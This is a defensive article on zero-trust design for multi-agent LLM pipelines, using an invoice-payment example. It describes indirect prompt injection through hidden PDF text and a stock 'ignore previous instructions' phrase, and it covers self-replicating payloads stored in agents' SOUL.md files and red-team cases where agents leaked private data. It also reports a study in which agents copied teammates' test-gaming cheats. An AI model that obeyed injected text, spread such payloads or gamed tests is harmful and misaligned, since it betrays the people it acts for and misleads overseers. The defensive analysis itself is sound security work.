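# Zero trust security inside pipelines of language-model agents

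## What zero trust requires and why agents make it hard

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system checks every request for access, regardless of where in the system it comes from. It developed in company networks as a replacement for the older practice of guarding the network's edge and trusting whatever got past it. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a software function to call and reads the result until it finishes a task. Companies now join several agents, often with models from different vendors, into pipelines that read mail, look up records and move money. The parts of such a pipeline constantly pass text to each other, and some of that text comes from outsiders, who can write instructions into it.

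Much of zero trust carries over to these pipelines, but its checks mostly verify who is making a request, and an attack on an agent usually arrives in content the agent reads.

### Zero trust in an ordinary network

The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was publicising the weakness of single, static perimeters in 2004, before John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. The standard account is still Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It describes a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender regards as already compromised. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* lists it among the foundational documents.

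Zero trust mainly aims to limit lateral movement. On a traditional network, an attacker who steals one clerk's password can go on to servers that have nothing to do with the clerk's job. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where everyone passes one checkpoint and then passengers, crew and staff share a boarding area, all trusted to the same degree. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. Because a checkpoint can't apply policy beyond its own location, zero trust moves checkpoints closer to the resources they protect and makes the zones behind them as small as possible.

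They set out seven tenets, which in shortened form are:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it runs. A place on the company's own network earns a device no trust.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource at a time, per session, with the least privilege that will complete the task.
4. A dynamic policy settles access. It uses the requester's identity, the state of its software and device, and sometimes its behaviour or the circumstances (the hour, the location, reports of an attack under way).
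5. The organisation monitors the security of all its assets, and a subverted or vulnerable machine may get less access or none.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing whether they may have what they ask for) come before access, and recur while the work goes on.
7. The organisation collects what it can about its assets, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

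The definition refers to decisions per request, while the third tenet refers to access per session and allows the requester to have been checked only "sometime recently". The difference is often minor for a person at a laptop. It matters for agents because an agent can read a hostile file halfway through a session, which makes earlier decisions out of date.

A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in front of the resource lets the request through or blocks it. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), breaks one such decision into steps. For example, when an accountant tries to open the finance database, her request reaches the enforcement point, which forwards it to the decision point with information about her, her device and the connection. The decision point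 applies its rules and may also use other sources, such as device health, threat reports and logs. It records its decision and returns it to the enforcement point, which opens or refuses the connection. The decision may differ if she tries again after hours from an unknown device in a foreign country. The default is to deny any request that no rule allows.

Rose and colleagues also separate the traffic that controls access from the traffic that carries the work. The decision and enforcement points communicate over a control plane, while ordinary files and messages travel on a data plane that has no direct access to the control plane. So nothing written in the accountant's spreadsheets should be able to change what she may open.

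These controls have drawbacks. If the decision point goes down or an attacker floods it, work can stop across the whole organisation. Anyone who can edit its rules can grant access to any resource it protects. New rules also tend to block some legitimate requests until someone tunes them.

Three working terms follow from the tenets. Least privilege means giving each component only the powers its current task needs. For example, an accountant can read last year's ledger but not delete it. Continuous verification means checking authority and behaviour at every action instead of once at the start. Rose and colleagues describe a human-resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. A system that tracks this history might raise an alert if the daily count passes 100. Microsegmentation means dividing a system into small isolated parts with controlled connections between them.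 In CISA's example, a traditional data centre network might put all its servers into one segment, where any compromised machine in the organisation could perhaps reach them. With microsegmentation, each server can connect only to the servers it needs for its function.

### Agents, tools and an invoice pipeline

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as reading mail or making a payment. Retrieval searches a store of documents and copies the relevant passages into the model's context, the text the model receives as input. A planner decides which agent or tool comes next. A pipeline is a set of agents, tools and retrieval systems that pass text to one another to finish a task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national cyber agencies, also lists memory as a usual part and warns that each part widens the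 attack surface.

The agencies advise organisations to align their controls for agents with NIST's zero trust guidance. NIST has its own project on agent identity, but ExecutiveGov reports that the project's concept paper excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using retrieved documents. Retrieval is one of the main ways outside text reaches a model.

Consider a company that pays its suppliers through a pipeline of five components, built on models from several vendors.

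| Component | Tools | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | `read_mail` | Opens incoming mail and extracts the invoice details |
| Retrieval agent | `search_contracts`, `read_vendor_record` | Finds the contract and the supplier's details on file |
| Planner | none | Calls the other agents and passes text between them |
| Payments agent | `schedule_payment` | Schedules the payment |
| Reporting agent | `send_email` | Emails a summary of what happened |

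Normally, a supplier emails a PDF invoice, and the intake agent reads it and returns the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The planner has the retrieval agent look up the contract and the vendor record. It then calls the payments agent with an amount and an account, and has the reporting agent send a summary to the finance department. The permissions are already narrow, since the planner has no tools and each of the other agents can do only one kind of task.

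Now a PDF arrives containing white text on a white page, which a person would not see but a text-extraction program would read. The hidden text contains instructions to pay a new bank account and to email copies of the company's contracts to an outside address. No single agent could carry out the second instruction, because the retrieval agent can read contracts but can't send them, and the reporting agent can send mail but can't read contracts. The attack works only if the request spreads from one agent to the next.

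### Prompt injection

This is a case of prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to a habit among developers, who join their own instructions and somebody else's content into a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a list of requirements. A candidate hides text in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

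In direct injection the attacker types the instruction in the user's place. In indirect injection the instruction sits in content that the agent reads while working, like the CV or the invoice, and the attacker needs no access to the system whatever. The usual way to sort an agent's inputs, which Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, adopt as their threat model, is to trust the developer's standing instructions and what the user types, and nothing else. Web pages, files, email, tool results, stored memory and the earlier outputs of other agents all count as untrusted. (Even the user's typing is a weak point, since an attacker may trick the user into pasting something in.)

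Under that rule, almost nothing in the invoice pipeline is trusted. Nobody types into the pipeline once it is running. The payments agent gets its instructions from the planner, which is also an agent, so the message that specifies whom to pay is untrusted text.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not transfer

Security engineers have met this kind of problem before, and solved it. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds a query by gluing text together:

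`"SELECT * FROM vendors WHERE name = '" + input + "'"`

If the input is `Acme`, the database looks up Acme. If the input is `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark in it closes the name early, the rest becomes part of the command, and the database returns every vendor, because 1 always equals 1. The cure is a parameterised query:

`SELECT * FROM vendors WHERE name = ?`

The structure of the command is complete before the input arrives, so the input can only fill the slot. Whatever it contains, the database will look for a vendor of that name and, in the attacker's case, find none. Narisetty and colleagues group SQL injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting because in all three a program treats an attacker's data as instructions. They argue that developers brought these attacks under control by changing the structure so that data could not act as instructions, rather than by getting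 better at recognising malicious input.

A prompt has no such slot, because English, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, and developers train models to follow instructions written in English. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes what is likely to come next. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put marks around the untrusted part or train the model to give it less weight. Both help, but the marks are tokens in the same sequence, and the training makes the model less likely to follow untrusted instructions without ruling it out. The model therefore has no separation between what NIST calls the control plane and the data plane. Its context is an implicit trust zone, like an airport boarding area, but with nowhere inside it to put another checkpoint.

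Sources disagree about whether prompt injection can ever be fully prevented. David C writes that it may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. Narisetty and colleagues go further and treat it as a structural fact that nobody can enforce the separation between instructions and data inside the model. They cite a study by Zverev and others, which found that current models kept no usable separation and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced one. That doesn't seem to prove that no future model could keep them separate. Anyone building a pipeline now has to use current models, so the disagreement hardly matters to them.

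Training can make successful attacks rarer. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which faced adaptive indirect injections in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They describe this as a failure probability that climbs toward certainty, which slightly overstates the risk. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some test scenarios are presumably much harder to attack than others. Even so, a hundred attempts is realistic, because a supplier can send that many invoices at almost no cost.

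The comparison with SQL also breaks down in another way, which even a perfect model would not fix. A parameterised query works because the input should not affect what the command does. An invoice, however, is supposed to affect what the pipeline does, since it supplies the amount and the payee. A fraudster can print a false bank account in the ordinary, visible field without injecting any instruction. Even if the model treats every word of the PDF as data, the money will still go to the wrong place unless something compares the account with the vendor record.

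### When every check passes

Suppose the company applies the network version of zero trust to the whole pipeline. Every check can work correctly and a poisoned invoice can still send money to the attacker. The email really is from the supplier's account, because the attacker is the supplier or has broken into its mailbox. The intake agent proves its identity to the planner with its own key, and the planner does the same to the payments agent. The payments agent has access only to `schedule_payment`, as least privilege requires, and the segments allow only these connections. The decision point approves the payment because the request comes from a known agent, during working hours, for a single payment that matches the amount on a genuine invoice.

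Authentication proves who sent a message, but not whose instructions it contains. The planner sent the order to the payments agent with valid credentials, but the account number in it came from the PDF. The payments agent has become a confused deputy, a component tricked into using its own legitimate authority for an attacker. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by fixing the program. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the weakness lies in how it handles text, and he recommends that designers limit the damage rather than rely on a fix.

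The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an attack similar to the invoice attack. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies blame excessive privilege, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls, and elsewhere in their guide they ask for a policy decision on each action. That would help a good deal in their scenario, but less in the invoice pipeline, where the privileges are already small and the payments agent's job is to pay suppliers. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents*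 (2026) acknowledges more generally that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

NIST anticipated part of this problem in 2020, when Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker who can interact with a software agent might trick it into acting on the attacker's behalf. They were writing about agents that help run a network's security, and one of their worries was that such agents log in with weaker proof of identity than people do. Stronger proof would not help the invoice pipeline, where no agent's identity is in doubt. Their tenets also apply only within the organisation, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, and the PDF comes from outside.

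*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems in which several models cooperate, proposes treating every model's output as potentially malicious and formally verifying it, which means proving mathematically that it meets a specification. A specification for a call to `schedule_payment` could require that the account match the vendor record and that the amount not exceed the contract. It is hard to see what the specification would be for a paragraph summarising an invoice. The survey also extends least privilege to the choice of model, sending each request to the least capable one that can handle it. That may save computing power, but a small model that can call `schedule_payment` is more dangerous than a large one that can't.

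Behavioural checks help a little more. Rose and colleagues point out that a system which judges each request in isolation can miss an attack that stays within the requester's normal role, so they prefer one that also considers history. History would help here because the company has always paid this supplier at a different account. But the decision point would need to receive the account number and the vendor record with the request, and the network version of zero trust mostly uses identities, devices and connections.

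David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule the second half of the attack fails, because a supplier may submit an invoice but may not read the company's contracts or choose where the reporting agent sends mail. However, a supplier may not schedule payments either, and every payment in this pipeline begins with a supplier's text, so the rule would block all payments. To avoid this, the decision point needs a record of which parts of a request came from the PDF and which came from the company's own records. Information-flow labels provide that record. They are tags that stay with a piece of data and show how far to trust its source.

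## Mapping how an injected instruction can travel

Labels on data help only if someone has worked out where the data can go. In the invoice pipeline, the hidden text in the PDF can reach `schedule_payment` only through a series of models that each read one text and write another. A map of such routes shows which ones end in an action the company would regret and how much of the attacker's text has to survive along the way.

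### Drawing the map

The map starts as four lists:

1. every point where text that an outsider wrote, or could have influenced, enters the pipeline
2. every message between components, including tool results and error messages
3. every store that outlives a task, meaning anything that a later task may read
4. every consequential action, meaning a tool call that moves money, sends information out or changes a record

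The next step is to follow the text forward from each entry point, recording which model reads it, what that model writes, and which component reads the result. A model's output counts as outside text if any of its input did, because nothing inside the model keeps outside text separate from the rest of its input. If the text lands in a store, the path continues through every component that reads the store, even a month later. This rule will flag some paths that no attacker could use, but reviewing a false path takes a few minutes, while missing a real one may lead to a fraudulent payment. A second pass should trace each argument of each consequential call back to every place its value could have come from. This tends to find entry points missing from the first list.

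The obvious entry point for the invoice pipeline is the mailbox, where an instruction could be in the email's subject line or body, the PDF or the file name. The contracts are another, since the supplier's lawyers probably drafted parts of them. So is the vendor record, which holds whatever the supplier once typed into a registration form. Tools are an entry point that is easy to forget. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a threat model from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, includes attacks through a tool's description, which a model reads when it chooses what to call, and through new fields in a tool's results.

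The planner sends a request to each of four agents and gets an answer from each, and those four never talk to one another, so there are eight kinds of message. The stores are the mailbox, the contracts, the vendor record, the list of scheduled payments, the sent mail and the logs. If the planner keeps notes from one invoice to the next, those are a store too, and probably the most dangerous one. The consequential actions are `schedule_payment` and `send_email`. Searching the contracts does no harm by itself, but it brings confidential text into the planner's context, and `send_email` can send that text outside the system.

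Joining the lists gives paths such as these, where a step means one model reading text and passing something on:

| Path | Steps | What has to get through |
|---|---|---|
| PDF → intake → planner → payments → `schedule_payment` | 3 | An account number |
| PDF → intake → planner → retrieval → planner → reporting → `send_email` | 5 | A request for contracts and an outside address |
| Contract clause → retrieval → planner → payments → `schedule_payment` | 3 | An account number |
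| Vendor record → retrieval → planner → reporting → `send_email` | 3 | An outside address |

The pipeline also has a loop if the reporting agent copies its summaries to the mailbox that the intake agent reads. Text from Monday's invoice could then come back on Tuesday in an email from the company itself.

The planner is the most exposed component on the map because every path crosses it, though a review of permissions would rank it as the safest, since it has no tools. Paul and Nandy's results also suggest that the planner, which they call the orchestrator, is exposed, as they name it as a target of nine of their 14 attacks.

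### How often one step works

Paul and Nandy built a pipeline of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. A payload is the text meant to make an agent do what the attacker wants. They wrote 50 payloads for each of the 14 attacks and revised the ones that failed in early rounds. The agents had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. An attack counted as successful if the targeted agent acted outside its permitted scope.

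| Where the attack comes in | Average success | Most successful attack | Counterpart in the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | Overriding instructions, 22% | None, since nobody types into it |
| Tool output | 43% | Poisoned document, 48% | Hidden text in the PDF |
| Message from another agent | 31% | Poisoned response, 36% | The intake agent's answer to the planner |
| The planner's coordination | 28% | Misrouted task, 32% | A contract search that the invoice doesn't need |

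These numbers are rough. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates, and all three models are now old, so the figures look high for a pipeline built today. But the payloads were a fixed set, and an attacker who keeps adjusting to a particular target would probably do better. The rates also describe single attacks on single agents, so none of them gives the chance that an injected instruction gets all the way from a document to a payment.

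The opening example follows an injected instruction along a whole path. A tool returns text telling a compliance agent to approve all requests, the agent sends the planner an approval, and the planner passes it on without checking again. The planner's job is to act on approvals, and this one no longer looks like an instruction from outside. A map should therefore mark messages that carry a verdict (approved, verified, matches the contract) as well as those that carry free text.

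They also tested four defences: signed messages, filters at each agent's boundary, tools restricted by role and a monitor for unusual traffic. They report that all four together cut the average attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their figures for the four categories average about 3.2%. The result for signatures is hard to accept as it stands. They say signing cut attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8% because injecting an instruction doesn't let an attacker forge a signature. But by their definition, a poisoned response is written by the compromised agent itself, which would sign it with its own valid key.

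### What survives a rewrite

Each model on a path summarises, extracts or rephrases what it reads, and leaves most of it out of its output. An attacker needs the payload to be in the part that each model passes on.

An injected instruction can spread by telling each agent to repeat it to the next, an attack Lee and Tiwari (2024) called prompt infection. They compared payloads with and without this copying instruction, and systems in which agents see all messages with systems in which they see only some. An agent that sees every message can read the original payload itself, whereas with partial sharing an earlier agent has to pass it on. The attack worked even with partial sharing. In simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, Lee and Tiwari also had the payload manipulate the score agents use to rank their memories, so that an agent would be more likely to recall it later. The models they tested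 are now several generations old, but most later experiments build on the idea.

Without help of this kind, payloads lose their effect as they pass between agents. In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this "toxicity disappearing". They countered it by tuning one suffix to make agents retrieve the poisoned text and another to make them replicate it. This improved their attack by about 24% when the agents formed a line, 19% in a star around one central agent, and 53% in a group of 100. The invoice pipeline has the star layout, with the planner at the center.

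Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues show this fading most clearly in *Mind Viruses* (2026). They had a language model write payloads that carried an ideology and urged agents to spread it, tested how far each one got, and had the model mutate the best ones for several generations. Many of the resulting payloads kept spreading while their content drifted. After some hops, a payload about American technological dominance had become an observation that the agents depended on Linux machines. Another about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the custom of greeting the next agent. The agents were retelling the message in their own words, and each retelling moved it towards something they found more acceptable. The evolutionary process eventually produced payloads that countered this drift by demanding word-for-word copying, sometimes with markers at the beginning and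 end of the block.

How much this protects the invoice pipeline depends on the path. To steal the contracts, an attacker needs a strange request to survive five steps, and ordinary summarising might well drop it. The false account number involves no unusual request. The intake agent's job is to extract the account number and pass it on exactly, so every accurate rewrite preserves it.

An agent can also improve an attack by rewriting it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, sent direct messages and traded goods. In one test, the attacker told an agent called Charlie that it was an "onboarding buddy" for another agent, Bob, and should ask about Bob's setup and report back. Charlie wrote a friendly introduction and expanded the request into a questionnaire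 instead of forwarding the message. Over five messages, Bob disclosed a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a pharmacy and an emergency contact, all of which Charlie passed to the attacker. Nothing in the messages Bob received pointed to the attacker. A filter for suspicious wording would have been most likely to catch the attack at the first message, before Charlie rewrote it.

Some influence may pass between agents without any visible request. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent towards a concept by prompting it with tokens that had no evident connection to that concept. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents but did not vanish. The messages contained no instruction that a reader could have found, which is one more reason to treat everything downstream of an entry point as outside text.

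### Chains and epidemics

Calculating the chance that a payload reaches the end of a particular path is different from calculating whether it will spread through a population of agents.

The chance that a payload travels a whole path is the product of the chances at each step. If every model passes the payload on half the time, the chance is 12.5% for a three-step path (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and about 3% for the five steps of the contract theft. Repeated attempts raise the risk. If the supplier sends 20 invoices and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 93% for the three-step path and 47% for the five-step one. The 50% is only an illustration. For an account number that every model is supposed to copy exactly, 95% per step may be more realistic, and a single invoice would then get through the three-step path 86% of the time.

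If each infected agent contacts *k* others and each contact has a probability *p* of passing on the infection, one infected agent leads on average to (*kp*)ⁿ newly infected agents in the *n*th generation. With *p* at 50%, the average number of new infections halves at every hop if each agent contacts one other, while four contacts each lead to eight new infections in the third generation. The infection grows when *kp* is above 1, which Papadopoulos and colleagues express as more than 1/*p* contacts per agent.

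The experimenters measured *p* in a setting they call the virus chain. Two agents, each on its own isolated machine, exchange messages for ten turns. The experimenters then wipe the agents' contexts, leaving only their files. The software copies one of those files, `SOUL.md`, into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of every session. Any agent that now carries the payload in its files meets a fresh agent, and the process repeats. The payloads in this part of the study were instructions to perform an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files or running an install script from an unknown source.

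The infection's spread depended heavily on where agents saved the payload. Agents that had saved it in `SOUL.md` infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because they woke up, overlooked the file or ignored its instructions, and never mentioned it. An infection grows at the 55% rate if each agent meets at least two others, and at the 17% rate if each meets at least six. About 88% of the infected agents had used `SOUL.md`, so the overall rate was near 50%. The map therefore needs a distinct mark for any agent-editable store that feeds a system prompt. Removing agents' permission to edit `SOUL.md` would not have stopped individual agents from being infected, but it would have made the infection much less likely to keep spreading.

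The study's other setting was a team of six coding agents, one of which carried a payload from the start and could only send messages. Payloads often spread when that agent could message everyone, but mostly failed at the second hop when it could reach the rest only through one intermediary. The planner is this kind of intermediary, so the result is somewhat reassuring and suggests using the most resistant model as the planner. Resistance varied widely between models and did not simply follow capability. In the virus chain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the experimenters planted the payload in its own `SOUL.md`, whereas GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

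Agents with a task were also less likely than idle ones to spread the payload, mostly because an infected agent would find leftover project files and work on the project instead of passing the payload on. Since agents in a business pipeline normally have work waiting, the virus chain's default setting probably overstates the danger for them in this respect.

A short warning helped more than anything else that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried. They added a paragraph to the agents' instructions that described "mind viruses" and told the agents not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. Spread practically stopped. They then ran their evolutionary search against the warning, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, and none of more than 150 payloads got past the first hop. This defence against self-copying text is very easy to add, and I see no reason for a builder to leave it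 out. However, it works by teaching the agent to recognise a request to propagate, which an attack such as a false account number on an invoice doesn't contain.

An attack on the Microsoft platform shows what happens at the threshold. The attacker sent one agent a message, disguised as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send it back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the message. All six agents in the test group complied. Each contacted one other agent and every contact succeeded, so *kp* was 1 and the message neither died out nor multiplied. It circulated for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls that the victims' owners would have paid for, until the agents reached their action limits. One successful run with six agents does not establish a rate, but these agents had weeks of history on the platform, unlike the blank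 agents in the virus chain.

Microsoft Research proposes several safeguards, including limits on the number of hops and logs of where information came from. A hop limit would have ended the relay game early, but it would not stop the attack on the invoice pipeline, which takes the same three steps as a legitimate payment. The logs would be useful in both cases.

In another of the Microsoft tests, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each told a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents checked, got their confirmation and handed over private information. One that refused wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". The planner could make the same mistake if it checked the bank account on the invoice against the one in the contract and the supplier had provided both documents. Before one source can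 count as confirming another, someone has to trace both back on the map and make sure that they don't start with the same outsider.

### Laboratory spread and the Moltbook archive

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such infections on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. They removed a large spam campaign from an archive of 1.4 million posts up to March 2026, which left 0.7 million. A keyword search for phrases such as "modify your soul" narrowed these to about 35,000. A language model judged about 2,000 of them, by some 400 authors, to be real attempts to spread something. The researchers then searched for other posts that shared links or phrases with these, or had a similar meaning.

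Some clusters looked like outbreaks but turned out not to be. In the largest, a post asked agents to write in a particular forum, append the whole invitation to everything they posted afterward, and save that rule in memory. Seven accounts posting in lockstep produced most of the traffic. Some other agents obeyed, so the instruction made a first hop, but when the seven accounts stopped, the rest soon stopped as well. The nearest thing to an exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, whose activity outlasted its main promoter a little. But people had also taken an interest in it and may have done some of the spreading.

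This is decent evidence that agents don't easily start epidemics on an open network, although the keyword search favoured blatant requests, and a payload that changed an agent's files without making it post would have left no trace in the archive. The experimenters also built a local copy of Moltbook, and their results there support the same conclusion. Their evolutionary search failed because agents distrusted social media posts and because unrelated posts diluted the payload. It had moderate success only on Gemini 3 Flash, and only after they had the install script overwrite the agent's `SOUL.md` directly, as conventional malware would.

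I think the Moltbook result offers little reassurance to someone who runs an invoice pipeline, because the conditions that protected Moltbook are mostly missing there. An agent on Moltbook can skip a post, but the planner reads every answer from the intake agent and has good reason to treat it as part of the job. A fraudster also doesn't need the instruction to spread widely, since three steps are enough to reach one payment and the pipeline has only five agents. The Moltbook result is more relevant to spread between companies, for example if a summary from one firm's reporting agent goes to another firm's intake agent.

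### Spread without an instruction

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another when nobody has injected anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program failed it. Cheating meant writing code that passed the faulty test. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to stop and report if they could not finish the task properly.

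Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the record still showed how to pass the test by cheating, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too.

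Vaid then planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

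The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread, through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

A map that follows only instructions would miss this channel, so the list of stores should include any record of what other agents did and whether the system accepted it. In the invoice pipeline, that could be the list of past payments. Suppose the payments agent must have a purchase order number before it pays, a genuine supplier never provides one, and the log shows that an earlier payment went through with the field filled with zeros. The agent is then in much the same position as Vaid's programmers, with a rule that blocks legitimate work and a visible example of how to get around it. Whether agents would copy a bookkeeping trick as readily as a coding one is unknown, because the study used only programming problems.

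How agents hand over work also seems to matter. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. So a pipeline that starts each invoice with a fresh context and a few notes would probably pick up fewer bad habits than one that keeps a single conversation running all day. The policy decision point can still use the payment history to check for unusual accounts, as long as the payments agent doesn't read it.

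## Identifying agents and tools and passing on authority

A payment system must identify which component is calling, and on whose behalf, before it can enforce rules about the route a request took. Many tools can't do this. IAMDevBox cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source tool servers in which 53% relied on static API keys, fixed strings that work for whoever holds them, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the usual standard for giving a program limited rights to use a service on someone's behalf. The figures are secondhand, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about agent identity, describes the same habits, such as people lending agents their own logins and leaving keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

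### Proving what a component is

A workload is a running piece of software, and workload identity lets it prove what it is without a stored password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload like any other and gives it exactly one identifier. The identifier may follow SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used framework. The payments agent's identifier might be `spiffe://company/payments-agent`.

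Anyone can copy a name, so the agent also needs a credential that ties its name to a cryptographic key. When the payments agent starts, a provisioning service examines it from outside, checking for example which machine it runs on and which software it contains. If the results match the company's records, the service issues a short-lived certificate and renews it for as long as the checks succeed. The agent then connects to the payment system using mutual TLS, in which each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. If there is a proxy between them, the agent's connection ends at the proxy and a new one starts there, so the payment system can't verify the agent's key through the connection. The agent can instead sign each request separately.

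Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do after stealing one and reduce the need to cancel credentials by hand. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the model any credentials. Ordinary code around the model holds them and attaches them to calls, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them. The instruction can still make the model request a call, and the code will attach the credentials as usual.

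The provisioning service checks only the software and the machine, so the agent keeps its identity when the model reads a poisoned invoice.

### One payment, three tokens

Suppose an accounts clerk starts the invoice run each morning. Her rights include editing vendor records, which the pipeline never needs to do. She logs in to the company's authorization server, which issues access tokens, and approves a shorter list of rights for the planner. A token is a signed record of who may do what, where and until when.

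*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a component can exchange one token for another as work moves down a chain. If the exchange uses impersonation, the new token names only the clerk, so the receiving tool can't tell that an agent is calling. If it uses delegation, the token names the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor. A pipeline should use delegation, since otherwise the payment system can't distinguish an agent's payments from the clerk's own.

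The invoice pipeline could use three tokens, all with the clerk as their subject. The lifetimes are only illustrations.

| Token | Who presents it, and where | Acting agent | Rights | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run token | Planner, at the authorization server only | None yet | Read mail, search contracts, read vendor records, schedule payments, send summaries | 1 hour |
| Hand-over token | Planner, at the payments agent | Planner | Schedule payments | 5 minutes |
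| Payment token | Payments agent, at the payment tool | Payments agent | Schedule one payment of 4,200 euros to one account | 1 minute |

To get the hand-over token, the planner sends the authorization server the run token and proof of its own identity. The server checks both. It also checks a field in the run token called `may_act`, which names the planner as the agent allowed to act for the clerk. The payments agent then does the same with the hand-over token, its own credential, and the amount and account it wants to pay. In shortened form, the payment token it gets back contains:

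```
{
  "aud": "payment-tool",
  "sub": "clerk@company",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company/payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company/planner" }
  },
  "scope": "payments:schedule",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "payment", "amount": "4200.00", "account": "XX-4471" }
  ],
  "exp": 1796461260
}
```

The `aud` field (for "audience") names the only service that should accept the token, and `exp` gives the time it expires. The outer `act` names the agent now acting, and the inner `act` names the agent before it. The payment details come from an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST recommends as a way to avoid broad, fixed rights.

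The standard by Jones and colleagues allows access decisions to use only the token's main fields and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only for information. So the payment tool can require that the payments agent is calling on the clerk's behalf, but under the standard it can't base its decision on whether the planner sent the request.

The narrowing isn't automatic either. The standard lets the authorization server decide whether a new token has fewer rights, so the company needs a rule that an exchange never adds rights. If an agent asks for "read" and "write" at two databases in one request, the token allows both actions on both databases, even if the agent only needed to write to one.

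Cancelling the run token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens made from it, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. If the clerk stops the run at 9:30, a payment token issued a few seconds earlier may still work, which is a good reason to have payment tokens expire after a minute. The scheme requires two extra requests to the authorization server for every payment, and payments stop whenever that server is down.

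### Shared keys and forwarded tokens

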